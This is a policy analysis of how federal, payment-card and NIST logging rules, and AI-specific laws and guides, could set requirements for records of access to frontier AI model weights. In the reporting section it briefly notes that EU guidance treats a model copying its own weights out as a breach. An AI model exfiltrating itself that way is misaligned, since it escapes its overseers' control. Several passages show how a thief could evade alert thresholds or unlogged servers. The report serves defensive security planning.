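# Federal and payment-card logging rules as benchmarks for records of access to AI model weights

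## The logging rules, their present status, and what a weight-access record is

A log is a computer system's record of what happens on it. An entry might show that a person signed in, a program opened a file, or a server sent data to an outside address. Security staff watch logs to detect intruders during a break-in, and investigators use them later to find out what the intruders did. Organisations that log too little tend to discover this after a break-in, when the evidence they need does not exist. Governments and industries have therefore written rules about what to log and how long to keep the logs.

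Thieves and foreign governments would like to have the weights of the most capable AI models. Anyone drafting a rule on recording who has accessed those weights will look first at existing logging rules, and three documents are the usual starting points. M-21-31 is a memorandum that the White House sent to US federal agencies in 2021. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to businesses that handle card payments, and the tenth of its twelve requirements concerns logging. SP 800-92 is a guide to log management from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. None of the three was written for companies that build AI.

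Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, rescinded M-21-31 with immediate effect on 22 May 2026 and replaced it with a new memorandum, M-26-14. M-21-31 is still a useful benchmark because it specifies details that M-26-14 leaves to agencies.

### Model weights and where a developer keeps them

An AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values by adjusting them a little at a time over a huge quantity of text and other data. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's account checks or monitoring, and can train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot revoke a copy the way it can close a customer's account.

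Copies of the weights are kept in several places. During training, the developer's software saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint and usually spans many files. A finished checkpoint goes into a central store, often rented from a cloud company. The servers that answer users' requests load it from there into the memory of their accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's arithmetic. Each running copy is called a serving replica. Researchers also load checkpoints to test a model or train it further, and backup systems may hold more copies.

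The later comparisons use a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters of two bytes each. A checkpoint occupies 2 terabytes (TB), which the developer stores as 400 files of 5 gigabytes (GB) each. Five hundred serving replicas, each running on one server, answer requests. Each replica reloads all the weights once a day, perhaps because a software update restarts it.

If every replica fetches every file from the central store, and each fetch makes one log entry, the store logs 200,000 file reads a day and sends out 1,000 TB. A thief who copies the whole checkpoint once adds 400 reads and 2 TB, an increase of 0.2 per cent, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the theft takes about 27 minutes. Real systems will differ from these figures. A server that keeps a local copy reads less from the store, and software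 that fetches each file in pieces may produce many log entries per file.

### What counts as a weight-access record

The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), the draft successor to SP 800-92, defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry in a log holds information about one event, which the guide defines as "an observable occurrence in a computing asset". Vought defines event logging as the "timely and consistent recording of significant activities" in an information system.

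The words "observable" and "significant" both affect which reads of the weights are logged. Logging software can't record an occurrence it can't observe, however serious it is. Whoever configures the system decides what counts as "significant", and an engineer who regards the daily reload of 500 replicas as routine could reasonably decide not to log it. The thief's 400 reads might then go unlogged too, if they came through an account that the replicas use.

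In these terms, a weight-access record is a log entry showing that a person, program or machine read, copied, moved, changed or deleted weights. In the example, one record might show that a replica's service account (an identity used by software rather than a named person) read file 212 of 400 at a certain second and that the data went to a certain server. A list of permissions is not a weight-access record, because it shows only who could have reached the weights.

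A reviewer may be a member of the developer's own security team, an outside auditor or a government inspector, and each would use the records somewhat differently. Vought gives federal agencies two logging objectives that transfer easily to weights. The first is continuous event monitoring, which means watching activity in real time and reacting to anything odd. For weights, that would mean noticing the theft during those 27 minutes, or at least before the intruder took a second checkpoint. The second covers threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics, which means establishing, after a known or suspected compromise, what an intruder did. The developer would then need to know whether the intruder took all 400 files or only 30, because a partial copy will not run as the complete model.

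An outside reviewer can also use the records to test the developer's claims. If a company reports that only 40 employees can reach the weights of its newest model, the permissions list may confirm this for the day of the visit, and the records can confirm it for the previous year. The records can do this only for the access routes they cover. An access route is any way of obtaining the weights, whether or not it creates a log entry, so an empty log is reassuring only if the reader knows that a theft would have been logged.

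### M-21-31 and its replacement

A spying operation led to the older federal memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to network-management software from the company SolarWinds and used it to enter several federal agencies, where they went unnoticed for months. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. The memorandum, dated 27 August 2021, carried out section 8 of that order, which concerned logging, and it cites SolarWinds in its first sentence. Shalanda Young was then acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies.

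M-21-31 bound federal agencies, with an exception for national security systems. Young ranked types of log by criticality level, from 0 for the logs most useful in detecting threats to 3 for the least, and graded agencies in four Event Logging tiers according to which levels they kept:

- **EL0:** the agency did not fully meet the requirements for logs at criticality level 0.
- **EL1:** it met them for level 0.
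- **EL2:** it met them for levels 0, 1 and 2.
- **EL3:** it met them for every level.

Each tier also had other requirements, such as protecting the logs and giving central security staff access to them. Agencies had one year to reach EL1, eighteen months to reach EL2 and two years to reach EL3. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), 20 of 23 agencies missed the final deadline of August 2023.

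OMB said it replaced M-21-31 largely because of cost, especially the cost of storing logs with no clear use. In an appendix to M-21-31, Young specified the data agencies had to collect for each category of log, with the acceptable formats and a criticality level. In the new memorandum, Vought instead lists eleven activities that an agency's logs must support, including determining which identity performed an operation, and asks each agency to plan the rest according to its own mission and risks.

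Much of the detail comes from a companion document, the Logging Reference Architecture. Vought gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian federal networks, 90 days to write it, and CISA published it at the end of that period, on 20 August 2026. According to *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026), the document covers how agencies should collect, transport, store, protect and validate log data across settings ranging from user identities to cloud services and industrial equipment, and includes design checklists. CISA calls it guidance, but Vought requires federal agencies to adhere to it on a fixed timetable.

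The timetable began to run on the day of publication. M-26-14 grades each system on maturity levels from 0 to 4, mainly by the share of equipment and requirements that the agency has covered. Counting from 20 August 2026 gives these dates:

| What every agency must do | Days allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Complete its logging plan | 90 | 18 November 2026 |
| Reach at least Level 1 | 120 | 18 December 2026 |
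| Reach at least Level 2 | 180 | 16 February 2027 |
| Reach at least Level 3 | 320 | 6 July 2027 |

As of early December 2026, agencies' plans are due, but no deadline for reaching a level has arrived, and Level 4 has no deadline. CISA must re-examine the architecture at least once a year. After each update, an agency has 30 days to revise its plan, 60 days to reach Level 2 and 120 days to reach Level 3. An agency that stops working on its logging after July 2027 could therefore be behind again within months.

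CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports conflicting expert views of the changeover. John Harmon of Elastic, a software company that sells tools for searching logs, praised the new memorandum for focusing on detecting threats in real time and for giving agencies room to fit logging to their work. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that OMB had withdrawn the old rule before the new guidance existed. He expected agencies to stop budgeting for logging for six months or more.

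M-26-14 contained a minimum baseline, including the eleven activities, from its first day, so "nothing" is too strong. But Leiserson had a point about timing, because no agency has a logging grade that it must meet during the 210 days from the rescission on 22 May to the first maturity deadline on 18 December.

### PCI DSS

The payment-card rules come from an industry body, the PCI Security Standards Council. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa formed it in 2006 to manage their security standards, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. They wanted one consistent set of protections for card data worldwide. Requirement 10, "Log and Monitor All Access to System Components and Cardholder Data", is the natural comparison for a rule about weights because it comes closer than anything in the federal memoranda to naming a particular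 asset and requiring a record of everyone who accesses it.

PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers any entity that stores, processes or transmits card data, or that could affect the security of such data. This includes shops, banks and payment processors. The organisations that run compliance programmes, such as card brands and acquirers (the banks that accept card payments on a merchant's behalf), decide who must comply; PCI SSC does not. The standard therefore binds entities mainly through their commercial relationships, and national or local law prevails where it conflicts with the standard.

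PCI DSS 4.0.1, published in June 2024, has been the only active version of the standard since PCI SSC retired version 4.0 on 31 December 2024. It corrects and clarifies version 4.0, published in March 2022, without adding or deleting requirements. Some requirements introduced in version 4.0 did not take effect until 31 March 2025.

PCI SSC is preparing a successor to PCI DSS v4.0.1 but has not published it. Its *Request for Comments* opened the next round of revision, with a comment period from 3 June to 20 July 2026, and invited suggestions on how the standard could support AI. Outsiders cannot easily follow the discussion because participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before downloading the document. Three days after comments closed, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) announced a new guide that still uses version 4.0.1.

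### SP 800-92

NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006) is the oldest and mildest of the documents. Kent and Souppaya wrote it under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which required NIST to produce security standards and guidelines for federal systems. No single incident prompted it. Many organisations were only beginning to think about log management at the time, and the guide gave them practical advice on building and running the necessary systems, but not step-by-step instructions for particular products.

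In M-21-31, Young instructed the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, to incorporate the memorandum's logging requirements into the next revision of SP 800-92. But the draft that Scarfone and Souppaya published in October 2023 adds no requirements for federal agencies and refers them to OMB's memoranda, including M-21-31, for the latest ones. The body of the draft is a four-part planning exercise in which an organisation reviews its current logging, defines the state it wants, documents the gaps and their causes, and plans how to close them. Scarfone and Souppaya deliberately left out detailed advice because they considered organisations' needs too varied.

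NIST took comments on the draft until 29 November 2023. It asked reviewers, among other things, whether the guide should cover storage periods and whether it should address new technologies such as generative AI. NIST's *Log Management* (2021), a project page last updated on 20 November 2025, describes the work of addressing public comments as under way. The 2006 guide stands until NIST completes the revision. The draft is now out of date in one respect, because it refers agencies to a memorandum that OMB has withdrawn.

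### When the rules could reach an AI developer

These documents apply to an AI developer only because of some other activity, not because it develops AI or holds valuable weights.

M-26-14 could apply to a developer that works for the government, because it covers every information system that an agency owns or operates and every one that a third party operates on the agency's behalf. If a developer ran a dedicated installation of the hypothetical model for a civilian department, with 20 of the 500 replicas set aside for it, those 20 servers would plausibly fall under the memorandum. The department would be responsible for complying and would have to bind the developer by contract. It is less clear whether the memorandum covers a department's ordinary subscription, because the developer runs that system for all its customers and the memorandum gives no test for when such a service is operated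 on an agency's behalf. Military and intelligence work may not be covered, because the memorandum excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

A developer can also come under the logging rules by taking card payments. If it sells subscriptions by card, it is a merchant, and PCI DSS applies to its cardholder data environment, meaning the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data. A sensible company keeps those systems well separated from its model servers. That separation fails if customers send card data to the model, as a shop might when it lets an AI agent handle refunds. The developer is then processing card data for someone else, and the servers that run the replicas could come into scope, including for Requirement 10. Even then, PCI DSS would protect the card numbers passing through the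 server, not the 2 TB of weights in its memory.

The Council's recent work on AI takes the same approach. It published *Security Considerations for AI Systems* in October 2026. The recommendations reported in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) are mostly about limiting what an AI system can do in a payment environment. For example, an organisation should give each system only the access its tasks require, and a human should explicitly approve any action an agent takes with unencrypted card data. One recommendation concerns the models themselves: organisations should keep an inventory of them that includes versions and hosting. The guidance is advisory, and existing PCI requirements take precedence over it.

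Private companies have no duty to follow SP 800-92, and CISA's architecture is similarly voluntary outside the federal government. CISA encourages critical infrastructure operators and state and local governments to measure their logging against it. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* identifies two appendices that can serve as free assessment tools. An AI developer could use them now to assess the logging for its weight storage.

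## What AI laws, security guides and developers now say about logging access to weights

Several documents written for AI developers cover model weights, but most focus on preventing theft and barely mention logs. As of early December 2026, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the AI laws of California and New York all address the security of weights, yet none requires a log of who has read them. The research organisation RAND recommends such a log, but its guide is voluntary, and its benchmarks largely leave open which events to record and how long to keep the records. Anyone who wants a rule that specifies those details will have to borrow from older logging rules or start from scratch.

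### Laws that address security but not logs

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the law's articles, mentions securing model weights as one way to do this and lists model theft among the threats to consider. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties of their own.

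California's *SB 53* regulates AI developers mainly by requiring them to publish information. It applies most fully to "large frontier developers", companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that have trained a model, or begun to train one, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer could plausibly satisfy this requirement by describing its encryption and access controls without mentioning logs.

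SB 53 defines "model weight" but not "unreleased". The term most naturally means weights that the developer has not made public, which would include those of a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers. On a narrower reading, the clause would stop applying once the product launched, which is when 500 replicas begin loading the weights every day.

The developer must by law comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it does not. A promise in the framework to log every read of the weights and keep the entries for a year would therefore be enforceable, even though the statute itself does not contain that requirement. A developer that promises only "appropriate monitoring" has much less to be penalised for, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

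New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats that law's clause on unreleased weights but adds that developers must describe their practices "in detail". The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

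A new office within New York's financial regulator will administer the RAISE Act. It may make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could presumably use these powers to make developers report how they log access to weights. It is less clear whether it could order them to keep logs, because the bill's examples of further requirements all concern sharing information.

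### The EU code's registry and alerts

The EU's more specific expectations are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is voluntary. The code also warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial online edition.

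A company that signs must decide which attackers it intends to withstand and then adopt security measures from an appendix. It need not do this for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Four of the measures come close to logging:

- a secure internal registry of every device and location where the company stores weights;
- access controls on those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, meaning one outside the company's control;
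- explicit authorisation of the people and software that may access the weights, which the company checks at least every six months;
- intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices, with a security team to watch for alerts.

The registry would list where the developer keeps the weights, and the six-monthly check would show which accounts may read them, but neither would record access to the weights. The copying alert would help if a thief sent the files straight to an outside machine. If the thief first copied them to another company server and took them out from there by a route the alert did not cover, the developer would have to rely mainly on its intrusion-detection tools to discover the theft.

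Software that alerts on copying must detect it first, so it already produces data that a log could record, but the code does not require signatories to keep that data. A signatory may also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective (Measure 6.2 in the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the code). A developer could therefore offer a full access log instead of the registry, or something weaker if it could justify the choice.

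The developer would have to make that case to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the Office a report describing all its security measures and any substitutes. If the developer relies on access logs, the report should describe them, but it does not have to include the logs themselves.

### Guidance that does mention logs

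The EU code names RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of guidance against which developers can compare their security. RAND drew on interviews with 31 experts and defined five security levels. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, while one at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and RAND builds up the logging measures gradually:

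| Level | Logging and monitoring measures added |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An access log or audit trail |
| SL2 | Logging of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of copies of the weights across the organisation's network |
| SL3 | Continuing manual monitoring of sensitive interactions; automated detection of anomalies |
| SL4 | Hardware protection for the monitoring logs; a comprehensive system that raises alerts from them |
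| SL5 | No further measure specific to logs |

RAND's benchmarks are the closest thing in AI security to a logging rule for weights, but developers could interpret them in very different ways. The benchmark tables do not define a "sensitive interaction", so each developer decides whether the replicas' daily reloads count. M-26-14 leaves the same kind of gap with "significant" activities. RAND's tables also do not specify how long to keep the logs.

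RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and it adds ongoing manual monitoring only at SL3. At SL2, an employee could therefore copy the model weights and leave a complete record that no one reviews.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so basic access logging is among the less controversial recommendations. They disagreed much more about SL4, where RAND introduces hardware protection for logs, and some thought the SL3 measures were already sufficient against every attacker. RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it leaves final decisions to each company's security team.

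A separate, undated RAND table of controls for model weights has 19 entries, including encryption, backups and a central inventory of models, but no access log. A developer that implemented only these 19 controls could be unable to establish who had copied the weights.

NIST may eventually produce something more formal. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts those controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a planned series of overlays that will address components such as model weights. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 2026, when NIST renamed it after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

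The only overlay draft on NIST's project page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. NIST (2026) lists event logging and the review of audit records among further controls proposed for inclusion, but does not yet explain how to apply them to AI. The outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's moderate set of general security controls in place, so the overlay would mainly add advice specific to AI, such as whether to log each read of a model file.

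The outline's advice on identities is more developed and would make weight-access records more useful. NIST suggests that organisations consider giving training pipelines and the services that run models their own unshared identities, and restrict each service account to particular model files. In the example, the thief's 400 reads barely show if all the replicas share one account, but if each replica has its own, they double that account's daily reads from 400 to 800, which a reviewer would almost certainly notice.

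NIST plans a separate overlay for AI developers, but its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes some of the necessary work as "resources pending". NIST had intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. Its project page, last updated on 20 October, listed neither draft. A finished overlay for developers is therefore unlikely before 2027.

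### Reporting a theft and keeping documents

Incident-reporting rules give developers an indirect reason to keep logs, because a company without them may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Under the EU code, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission expressly includes the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights out. The report must give the start and end dates and the chain of events, but only to the best of the company's knowledge, so a developer with poor logs can comply by recording that it does not yet know.

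California and New York set a much higher threshold for reporting. In both states, unauthorised access to weights or theft of them is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could take the whole 2 TB checkpoint without triggering that clause, and the developer might have nothing to report until someone used the stolen model to hurt people. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

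These documents also set storage periods that readers could mistake for rules on logs. The EU code requires signatories to keep information gathered about serious incidents for at least five years. This probably covers log entries that a developer collected while investigating a theft, but it does not cover entries deleted before anyone suspected one. The code's ten-year period covers descriptions of the model and its safety measures. The five-year period in both state laws applies to text that a developer redacts from its published documents.

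| Document and status | Requires an access log? | Names the events? | Storage period for logs? | Tamper protection? | Lets an outsider see the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission code; voluntary | No; registry and alerts instead | Copying to unmanaged devices, for alerts | None for routine logs | None specified | No; the AI Office receives descriptions |
| California Legislature, SB 53; binding | No | No | None | None specified | No |
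| New York State Senate, amended RAISE Act; binding from January 2027 | No | No | None | None specified | No; the state may add reporting duties |
| NIST outline; draft guidance | Proposed for inclusion | Not yet | None in the outline | None in the outline | No |
| RAND security levels; voluntary | Recommended from SL1 | "All sensitive interactions" from SL2 | None in the benchmarks | Hardware protection at SL4 | Not specified |

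### How to read a developer's framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies for managing the risks of their models before any law required them to. In 2024, RAND found that voluntary policies of this kind treated security as critical but did not yet include concrete plans for it. The California Legislature found that major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, but that some were still not reporting consistently or in enough detail.

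A developer's statement that it logs all access to model weights is more binding in a framework under SB 53 than in a voluntary security report. The company could abandon a practice described in a voluntary report at any time. Under SB 53, it must follow its framework until it changes it. It may weaken the logging commitment, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

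A framework that does not mention logs is poor evidence that the company keeps none. The company may have redacted the passage or thought basic logging too ordinary to mention. Many of RAND's experts understood that organisations had already adopted many of the recommended measures, especially at the lower levels, where access logging first appears. Most frontier developers therefore probably log some access to their weights. It is harder to tell from outside whether those logs cover every file read by a service account or only employee sign-ins.

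### How much detail to publish

The case for publishing more is that "we log access" can describe very different practices. One company might keep a record of every file read for two years, while another keeps a week of employee sign-ins. Customers, researchers and rival companies can't tell the two apart unless the companies publish details. RAND similarly argues that flexible security frameworks, which leave companies to define their own needs, can lead to very different ideas of good security. This may be reasonable when the companies bear the losses themselves, but it is a problem when a theft could harm society.

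The argument against publishing these details is that attackers can use them too. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes designating sensitive details of the system that protects the weights. Suppose the developer in the example publishes that an alert goes off when one account reads more than 100 files in an hour. A thief could then take 90 files an hour without triggering the alert and have the whole checkpoint in under five hours. A public list of systems that produce no logs would help a thief even more.

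The objection is strong for alert thresholds and gaps in coverage, but much weaker for the basic commitments. A capable thief will already assume that the developer logs file reads. RAND recommends, at SL3, that employees know the company monitors interactions with the weights. Federal agencies and card-payment businesses have worked under published minimum logging rules for years. The storage period is less clear-cut, because a patient intruder who knew it would know how long to wait for the evidence to disappear. Publishing a minimum reveals less than publishing the actual period, since the company may keep its logs longer.

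California and New York let developers make the first decision about which redactions to their disclosures are necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expects developers to redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports, because the frameworks deal more with cybersecurity. The law firm ZwillGen warns that excessive redaction could make the disclosures less effective.

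Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the full report, redacted only where national security law requires it, while the public gets a summary from which the developer may remove sensitive details. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text but sets up no regular process for officials to read it. In New York, the new office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which could let officials read the passages on logging that the public can't see.

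## How each rule decides which systems must be logged

The benchmark documents use four different methods to determine which systems must be logged. M-21-31 ranked types of log. M-26-14 sets the share of an agency's equipment that must produce usable logs. PCI DSS covers every system that handles card data or could affect its security. SP 800-92 lets each organisation set its own priorities. The PCI DSS method suits model weights best, but it works only if the developer knows where every copy is.

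### Ranking types of log

The table appended to M-21-31 assigns each category of log, such as firewall or database records, a criticality level from 0 (most useful) to 3, regardless of how valuable the system that produced it is. File-access logs from a server that holds lunch menus therefore get the same level as those from a server that holds personnel records.

An agency's tier depended mainly on which levels it had covered. EL1 required level 0, EL2 required levels 0 to 2, and EL3 required all four. Every component of the agency had to qualify, so one bureau that missed a single level 0 category left the whole agency at EL0. Young told agencies to start with their high-value assets and high-impact systems, but this order did not affect the tier.

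The systems that handle model weights are spread across all four levels. Suppose the developer in the example runs each replica in a container, a package that holds a program with everything it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same server. Each container starts from a template called an image. An engine runs the containers on each server, and other software manages all 500 servers as one cluster. A small group of containers that run together in the cluster is called a pod.

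| Part of the developer's system | Closest category in M-21-31 | Criticality level | First tier that required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central store of checkpoints | Cloud storage file access | 0 | EL1 |
| Operating system of each server | Linux file and object access | 0 | EL1 |
| Virtual machines, if the replicas run on them | Virtualisation system | 1 | EL2 |
| Templates for the replicas | Container image | 2 | EL2 |
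| Software that runs the containers | Container engine | 2 | EL2 |
| Activity across the cluster | Container cluster and pod events | 3 | EL3 |

This ranking covers the central store well. The general cloud category includes file-access logs, the Amazon category includes access logs for its S3 storage service, and the Google category includes storage and data-access logs. The Azure category lists no storage log, so an agency that used Microsoft's cloud had to rely on the general category. From EL1 onwards, an agency that kept the hypothetical model in cloud storage should have had a record of the thief's 400 reads.

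The ranking works less well for the 500 copies already loaded onto servers. An intruder who controls the cluster could start an extra container on one of these servers to copy the weights. The level 3 category covers records of who used the container management tools, which commands reached the containers, and what changed across the cluster. An agency could reach EL2 without any of these records, and most agencies had not gone beyond EL2 by the deadline.

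The gap is probably narrower than it appears in the table. At level 0, an agency had to log file access and transfers to remote machines on the Linux servers underneath the containers. At level 2, it also had to keep the container engine's audit log and watch for unexpected network connections. An EL2 agency might therefore have recorded the copying but not who ordered the extra container. This would have depended largely on what the agency classed as part of the engine or the cluster, because both categories include management logs.

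The table also lists some types of log at more than one level, which would cause disagreements about how to classify access to weights. "File and object access" appears at level 0 for operating systems, level 1 for virtual machines, and level 2 for applications and the operating systems inside containers. When a replica reads a weight file, an agency could plausibly assign the event to level 0 or level 2. Logs from data-loss-prevention software, which watches for sensitive files leaving the network, appear both in level 0 lists and as a separate category at level 2.

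A rule for weights could keep this method but change the levels, putting cluster events at level 0. The table would still need regular revision. The 2021 version has a category for mainframes but none for AI accelerators, which hold each replica's weights in memory.

Some of the required logs also take much more work to produce than others. Cloud.gov is a hosting platform that the US General Services Administration runs for federal agencies. According to its *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*, agencies on the platform got EL1 support automatically, but they had to configure log forwarding and their own applications' logs to reach EL2 or EL3. An AI developer should expect a similar split, in which its cloud company can supply records of reads from storage but the developer must make its model-serving software record what it does with the weights.

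### Leaving the priorities to the organisation

In SP 800-92, Kent and Souppaya advise an organisation to define its own logging goals and then rank them by weighing the reduction in risk against the time and resources needed. The guide has no fixed ranking that could go out of date. A developer that followed this advice carefully would put the checkpoint store and the serving cluster first, and add hardware to the list when buying it.

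A developer could also decide that detailed logs from 500 replicas cost too much and still be following the guide. The method is reasonable for planning but a poor basis for a binding rule, because much of the harm from a theft could fall on people other than the developer.

*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a guide on the Australian government's cybersecurity website, offers a compromise. It ranks the log sources an organisation should connect to its security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs from many systems and raises alerts. The guide presents this ranking as a starting point for a typical office network, and organisations may need to change the order to fit their own threats, capabilities and costs. A rule for model weights could similarly set a default ranking for AI developers and require them to give reasons for moving a source down.

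Under CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, the companion to M-26-14, agencies answer a series of questions, starting with which security outcomes their logging must support and what data those outcomes require (Barmettler, 2026, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*). Barmettler writes for Swish, a contractor that sells agencies logging assessments, so the account is partly marketing, but the method is sensible.

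For the developer in the example, one outcome might be to establish within a day whether an intruder had copied all 400 files. That would take logs from:

- the central store;
- every server that holds a copy;
- the network connections leading out of the company;
- the system that issues accounts and permissions.

An outsider could thus follow and criticise how the developer chose which systems to list. The list would still depend on the outcome the developer chose. A developer that only wanted to know which employees had signed in would list far fewer systems.

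The architecture also covers AI systems directly. According to Barmettler, agencies should log users' prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, its outputs, the decisions and actions of AI agents, and each model's lineage (its origins and versions). These records would help an agency notice that someone had manipulated a model. They would not show that someone had copied the model's files unless an AI agent did the copying.

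### Counting the assets covered

M-26-14 uses two percentages, which it applies to each information system separately. The first is the share of the system's assets that the agency has entered in a central inventory of hardware and software. The second is the share of those inventoried assets for which the agency can search and retrieve the logs that its own logging plan requires. From Level 2 upwards, the agency must update the inventory data every day.

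Suppose the developer applied these thresholds to its 500 serving servers and had a complete inventory. Coverage of 90 per cent would leave 50 servers without usable logs, and 95 per cent would leave 25. Each of those servers holds all 2 TB of the weights. The central store would still log the daily reload, but an intruder could copy the weights from an unlogged server without accessing the store.

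Percentages work better for assets that an organisation divides among its machines. If a company spread a million customer files evenly over 500 servers, failing to log 50 of them would put about 100,000 files at risk. If each server holds a full copy of a model's weights, one unlogged server exposes the whole model. At 90 per cent coverage, an intruder who picked a server at random would have a one in ten chance of finding an unlogged one, but a capable intruder would search for one.

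At Level 3, an agency must list 90 per cent of its assets in an inventory and have usable logs for 90 per cent of the listed assets. This guarantees usable logs for only 81 per cent of all its assets.

| Maturity level | Minimum share of assets in inventory | Minimum share of inventoried assets with usable logs | Guaranteed share of all assets | Servers out of 500 that could lack usable logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
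| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% | 325 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 180 |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 95 |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | about 90% | 48 |

These are worst cases, since an agency may happen to collect logs from a server that is missing from its inventory. But the inventory figure is itself uncertain, because calculating it requires knowing how many assets exist, including those the agency has failed to list. The agency can compare its inventory with a scan of its network, but a server that neither method finds is left out of the percentage. A server that a researcher rents in the morning and deletes in the afternoon might never appear in an inventory updated once a day.

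The result also depends on where the agency draws the boundary of a system. If the 500 servers belonged to one system with 4,500 office laptops, an agency could log every laptop and none of the servers, and still report 90 per cent. A narrow boundary helps, but in the earlier example of a government department with 20 replicas of its own, 95 per cent coverage would still leave one server unlogged.

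The thresholds are minimums for a grade and do not permit agencies to ignore their remaining systems. Vought requires agencies to pursue monitoring and investigation for all their information systems, and the minimum baseline includes logs that identify which data someone accessed, modified or destroyed. The architecture must also emphasise high-value assets and high-impact systems. An agency that left all its replicas unlogged would probably breach these requirements, but its coverage percentage would not show the breach.

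The percentage also does not measure the quality of the logs. Edwards reports that each agency decides in its logging plan what to collect beyond the baseline, although CISA provides a template for the plan. Two agencies could therefore both reach 90 per cent with quite different records. According to Help Net Security, CISA warns in its architecture that a fully connected log source can still be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. A replica server that reported only how much data it sent each day might count as covered, but its logs would not show whether the data included weights.

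### Why percentages suit federal agencies better than AI developers

Percentages make much more sense for the federal agencies OMB wrote them for. A large department may run thousands of different systems, including laptops, old databases, door locks and industrial equipment, and some of these cannot produce logs. Barmettler reports that agencies can cover such devices by monitoring the network around them or by collecting data at a gateway. Each kind of equipment may need its own solution, so requiring agencies to cover every device could divert a lot of money from more important work.

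Agencies had trouble meeting M-21-31's all-or-nothing standard. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributed their difficulties to a lack of staff, technical problems with logging, and limits on sharing information about threats, according to Federal News Network. The old tiers also concealed progress, because a department with one deficient bureau had the same EL0 rating as a department that had barely started. Under M-26-14, agencies report the percentage of their systems at each maturity level, which gives OMB a better idea of their progress.

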